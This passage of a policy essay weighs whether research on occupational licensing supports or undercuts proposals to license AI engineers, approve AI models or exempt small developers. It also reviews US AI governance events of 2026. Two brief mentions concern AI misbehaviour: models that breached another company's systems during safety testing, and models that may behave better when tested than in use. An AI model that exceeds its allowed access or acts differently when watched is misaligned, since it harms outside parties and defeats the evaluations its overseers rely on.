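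Practitioners may have founded some associations because they already wanted a license. If so, the effect of having an association is smaller than 20 points, but the figure is still evidence that incumbents sought regulation and often got it.

Competition from immigrants had a similar effect before 1940. Because immigrants choose where to live and work, and a state's laws might influence that choice, Carollo and colleagues predicted the competition in each occupation from where earlier immigrants from the same country had settled and which jobs they held in other states. One additional immigrant per native-born worker over five years, which would be an enormous inflow, raised the likelihood of regulation by 11 percent. Many of the early laws required citizenship or English, so some legislators may have had immigrants in mind.

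States eventually replaced more than half of their certification and registration rules with licensing, and they permanently repealed less than 5 percent of all the occupational regulations studied. Many of the repeals came after the occupation had nearly disappeared, as with horseshoers and watchmakers. The shift to licensing is a reason to doubt that registration will remain a mild alternative, though the pattern was strongest long ago. Before 1940, a state that already registered an occupation was much more likely to license it in any given year, but after 1980 the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

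The evidence so far favors the critics, but risk to the public also mattered. Carollo and colleagues scored occupations by how much harm a mistake could do and how much workers decide for themselves. An occupation one standard deviation riskier than another was about 7 percentage points more likely to be regulated in a given state, and greater complexity made about the same difference. States licensed physicians, pharmacists and lawyers first, and hairdressers and manicurists decades later. Some licenses also originated outside the occupation. Around 1990, for example, federal law required states to license commercial drivers and nursing assistants in long-term care.

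Carollo and colleagues retell a possibly apocryphal story about a governor who asked members of a trade whether they wanted a license to protect the public or to create a monopoly. Their spokesman replied, "Governor, we're interested in a little of each."

### Why a useful license can be too strict

In the authors' economic model, both motives can produce a license that helps the public but requires too much. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state is considering two required courses. The basic course costs a worker the equivalent of $1,000 a year and makes the work worth $2,000 more to buyers. In the model, pay rises by between $1,000 and $2,000, depending on how easily buyers and workers can go elsewhere. If pay rises by $1,500, newcomers gain $500 a year, and the state should require the course.

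The advanced course also costs $1,000 a year but adds only $400 in value. Pay rises by perhaps $700, because some people avoid the occupation unless it compensates them for the training. Newcomers are $300 worse off than with the basic course alone, and the state should not require the advanced one. But incumbents who are exempt from the training gain the full $700, so their association will lobby for it as well. A politician who gives the association any extra weight will set the standard higher than is best for the public.

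The standard an association wants depends on how much training costs incumbents compared with the average worker. If the costs were equal, the association would want the standard that is best for everyone. If incumbents' costs were higher, the standard would be too low. Carollo and colleagues expect incumbents' costs to be lower in most cases, because of grandfathering and because association members tend to be more skilled than average. That would make the standard too high. They don't measure how far real standards exceed the best ones, but the model fits the finding that tougher dental exams raised prices without giving Air Force recruits better teeth.

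Hair braiding is an extreme case of this problem. Most occupations that score low on both risk and complexity are unlicensed in most states, with the notable exception of barbers and cosmetologists, who need a license in every state. Braiders then had to meet the same standards, though most of the required training had nothing to do with braiding. A medical board may also exclude competitors, but the training it requires is relevant to practicing medicine. The second premise, that incumbents seek licenses and make them stricter, is correct but incomplete, because danger to the public also helps explain which occupations states license and how early.

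## Whether the findings carry over to AI developers

The critics' third premise is that licensing AI developers resembles occupational licensing in the respects that matter. Most AI proposals would license companies or approve models. The research on barbers and opticians applies best to a proposal by Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, that would license people instead.

### Licensing the engineers

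Sharma wants federal or state law to require a license to build AI. A body of AI engineers would write binding codes of practice and set the license requirements, which might include particular degrees, an exam and work experience. If an engineer failed to check training data for privacy violations, a colleague or a member of the public could report it, and a professional board could impose a fine or take away the license. Victims of bad engineering could sue for malpractice, and courts would judge the engineer by the profession's own standards.

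The scheme is meant to help engineers stand up to their employers. If a company wanted to skip a safety check, its engineers could refuse on the grounds that they might lose their licenses.

Sharma also claims that her scheme would help competition. She argues that talent will gather around the incumbents if the government licenses companies or products, whereas licensed engineers could leave, start rival companies and show their credentials to investors.

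Engineers would keep their licenses when they changed jobs, but they can already leave without one. In August 2026, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving with three senior colleagues to found a startup called Discovery Loop (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Investors, including Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded it without any license to reassure them. Alphabet is also providing computing resources for at least the first year. A credential might do more for less famous engineers, but a certificate could serve as well as a license, and neither would provide the computing power.

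If a license also made engineers scarcer, as Kleiner and Soltas found in other occupations, the shortage would do more harm to a startup that is still hiring than to a company that already has its engineers, especially if grandfathering covered the incumbents' staff. Sharma's argument about information is better. A profession can require its members to share what they learn about serious risks, much as the American Medical Association condemns doctors who withhold new techniques for personal gain. Smaller companies would benefit, though a disclosure law could have the same effect.

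The licensing body would also decide what counts as AI engineering. Sharma sees this as useful flexibility, but cosmetology boards used a similar power to require hair braiders to get a cosmetology license. She concedes that professions have "protectionary barriers" but still prefers licensing because she thinks the alternatives are worse.

Software engineering is the nearest precedent. In *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, Hadley (2022) finds it discouraging. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. The Association for Computing Machinery, a leading professional society, opposed licensing as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. A national exam followed in 2013, but only 81 people took it before the examiners' council dropped it in 2019. Hadley attributes the failure to weak interest outside Texas, broad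 exemptions within it and little enforcement. In *Licensing AI Engineers*, the security expert Schneier (2024) sees the appeal of Sharma's licensing proposal but doubts that it is feasible.

The episode doesn't fit the critics' account well either. They expect a trade to seek its own license, but here a leading society opposed it. The exemptions were so broad that the license probably kept few people out, and it also seems to have failed as a safeguard.

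Hadley also points out that AI failures can rarely be traced to one person, which would make malpractice suits against individual engineers hard to win. Sharma answers that the codes could require engineers to document their decisions, as doctors keep notes on their patients.

### Harm to people outside the sale

Most of the licensing studies examine whether the average customer gets better work, but the case for licensing AI rests on rare, large harms to people other than the customer. In Sharma's example, a city commissions a bridge, but its citizens die if it collapses. Likewise, someone who pays for a chatbot may lose nothing when it helps another user build a biological weapon.

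A study of ordinary quality would probably miss this kind of benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model release in 100 causes a disaster costing $100 billion, and that licensing would cut the risk to one in 200. Licensing would then prevent $500 million of expected damage per release. But a researcher who compared 20 licensed releases with 20 unlicensed ones would have about a three in four chance of finding no disaster in either group. Customers' ratings would not reveal the difference, and neither would Kleiner and Soltas's method, which leaves out externalities.

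A critic therefore can't use the licensing studies to show that licensing AI wouldn't prevent disasters, though this doesn't prove that it would.

AI development has already done some harm to outsiders. Nolan reports that by August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that one of their models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but a license that covered only public release might not have prevented them, which supports the argument for regulating development as well.

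Critics reply that a regulator may not be able to test for the harms that matter. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) argues that a drug's chemistry is fixed and its risks are measurable, while an AI model can respond in countless ways to countless requests. Developers cannot eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, so he thinks a government certificate would give "at most a false sense of security". He would rely instead on lawsuits and on companies' own caution. As an example of that caution, he cites Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026 after finding that it could discover and exploit security flaws across the digital economy.

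That example also weakens his argument. Anthropic found the danger by testing, and a regulator with the same access might have found it too. A test can detect one dangerous ability without certifying that a model is safe in every respect. Lawsuits come after the harm, and a company cannot fully pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as required testing combined with the power to refuse permission, and examines what makes it work for drugs. A drug is a particular molecule, so results from thousands of patients all concern the same product. Researchers know many of the likely harms, such as liver damage, and can estimate their probability. Regulators can see who is developing a drug and whether the trials took place.

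AI fits these conditions poorly. Users can change a model's abilities after approval by training it further or connecting it to other software. Testers mostly look for dangers that someone has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in use. Even the FDA struggles with enforcement. One study of a group of drugs approved in 2008 found that five years later, their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research.

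Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval for AI. The FDA's powers grew slowly. The 1906 drug law let officials act only after a drug was on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness became mandatory in 1962. Regulators might likewise learn what to test from reporting and registration rules for AI. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this gradual approach is risky because the worst harms may be hard to recover from.

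Delays in approval also harm people. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says that the FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol three years after Europe did, and then took another decade to approve it for high blood pressure. A similar delay to a model could hold back medical research or security repairs. But drug approval takes much longer than the 30-day review that the US government introduced in 2026.

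### What compliance costs do to entry

Critics have a stronger argument when they say that a license can protect large companies from smaller competitors. Suppose that complying with a license costs any developer $10 million. That would add 1 percent to the cost of a $1 billion training run, which a leading company could easily absorb. It would add 50 percent to the cost of a $20 million run, which might stop a startup from trying.

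An exemption for training runs under $100 million would spare the startup the compliance cost, and only its larger rival would pay it. But the exemption would create an obstacle at the threshold. A developer that went from a $95 million run to a $105 million one would pay $20 million more, half of it for compliance.

The exemption threshold also has to rise with the industry's spending. If every developer's spending triples each year and the threshold stays at $100 million, then after two years the startup will spend $180 million and need a license, even though the leader will spend $9 billion, still 50 times as much. Compliance will then cost the startup 5.6 percent of what it spends on its training run, compared with 0.1 percent for the leader.

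Updating the threshold is simple if only spending changes, but harder if dangerous abilities become cheaper to develop. Suppose that a model able to help design a biological weapon first requires a $1 billion training run, and that the cost falls by 90% each year. After two years, a $10 million run is enough. A spending threshold of $100 million would not cover that model. A capability threshold would, but compliance would double the developer's costs. Exempting the developer would protect competition, but it would also exempt a model as dangerous as the one that first justified the rule.

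Waiting for approval also costs developers money. Out of Control puts the life of a typical model at 10 to 15 months, so a 30-day review would use up 7 to 10 percent of it. The wait would be harder on a startup with a single product than on a company that can keep selling older models.

An optician trains once for an occupational license, and grandfathering can spare incumbents even that. Under product approval, a leading developer would need permission for each new model, just as a newcomer would. Carpenter and Ezell note that the need for repeated approval gives even a profitable drug company a reason to behave well, because its future income depends on it. Incumbents would still have an advantage in experience and staff.

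Defenders of licensing can add that the cost of training already keeps most companies from building frontier models, as Altman said in 2023. This is a good reply if the rule covers only billion-dollar models. However, Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may work better where a few firms dominate, because officials have fewer to watch. A regulator might therefore have little reason to object if its rules discouraged new entrants.

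### Who wants the rule, and who decides

AI companies have not campaigned steadily for licensing. Altman asked for it in 2023, but in May 2025 he reportedly told senators that he opposed requiring government approval before release. Khan (2026) reports in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a blueprint in June 2026 for a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law.

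Lyons doesn't doubt that Altman's safety concerns were sincere, but says his 2023 request for licensing surprised economists less than most people, since regulated industries have often wanted protection from competition. Altman's later reversal doesn't fit that explanation well, because a company that expected a license to protect it should have kept asking for one. But OpenAI may have decided that needing approval would hurt it more than help it. Self-interest can explain either position, so Altman's statements are weak evidence about what a license would do.

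The events of 2026 are better evidence. In the spring, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration might require advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. The White House soon softened this position, and on June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary scheme under which officials could review powerful models for up to 30 days before launch.

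Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to take its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its newer model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Five Democratic senators then asked what standards the government had applied, what legal authority it had used, and how a company could appeal (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*).

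This looks more like official discretion with few visible limits than regulatory capture, since incumbents who controlled the rules would hardly have used them to withdraw their own best products. The research on occupational boards offers little evidence about such discretion. Unlike the dentists on a licensing board, officials at the Commerce Department do not compete with the companies they regulate.

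The next stage looked more like the process that critics had predicted. In late July, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic read a draft of the review framework and submitted edits, though an official said that many more companies were involved. On August 4 the White House discussed the finished version with leading AI companies. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. The June order allows officials to classify the tests that determine which models are covered, and leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

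Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the result a "de facto licensing regime", and smaller developers feared that it would entrench the leaders. But the framework appears to exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which many of the leaders' challengers release. Incumbents trying to burden their rivals would presumably have included these models. Some open-weight developers still worry about the exemption, because customers may prefer models that the government has reviewed.

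Companies have also had chances to influence Congress. Sludge's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026) reports that congressional staff returned from a visit to Austin four days before two House members released a 269-page draft AI law. The trip shows that companies had access to the staff, but not that they changed the text. The draft would have required large developers to have outside safety audits twice a year.

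In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by a board-level committee (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called the promises "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce them. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the agreement as a path toward self-regulation but noted that it left questions open.

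Self-regulation should also make critics of licensing boards uneasy, since it too lets incumbents write the standards. Unlike a licensing board, the six companies cannot bar anyone else from the market, though that could change if the government later made their standards compulsory. Officials have already set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors.

Congress had not passed a licensing law by early December. In September, Senate negotiators worked on a draft that would have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By the end of the month, the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026). A Republican objection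 then blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore, 2026).

Three newer proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford say it would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws.
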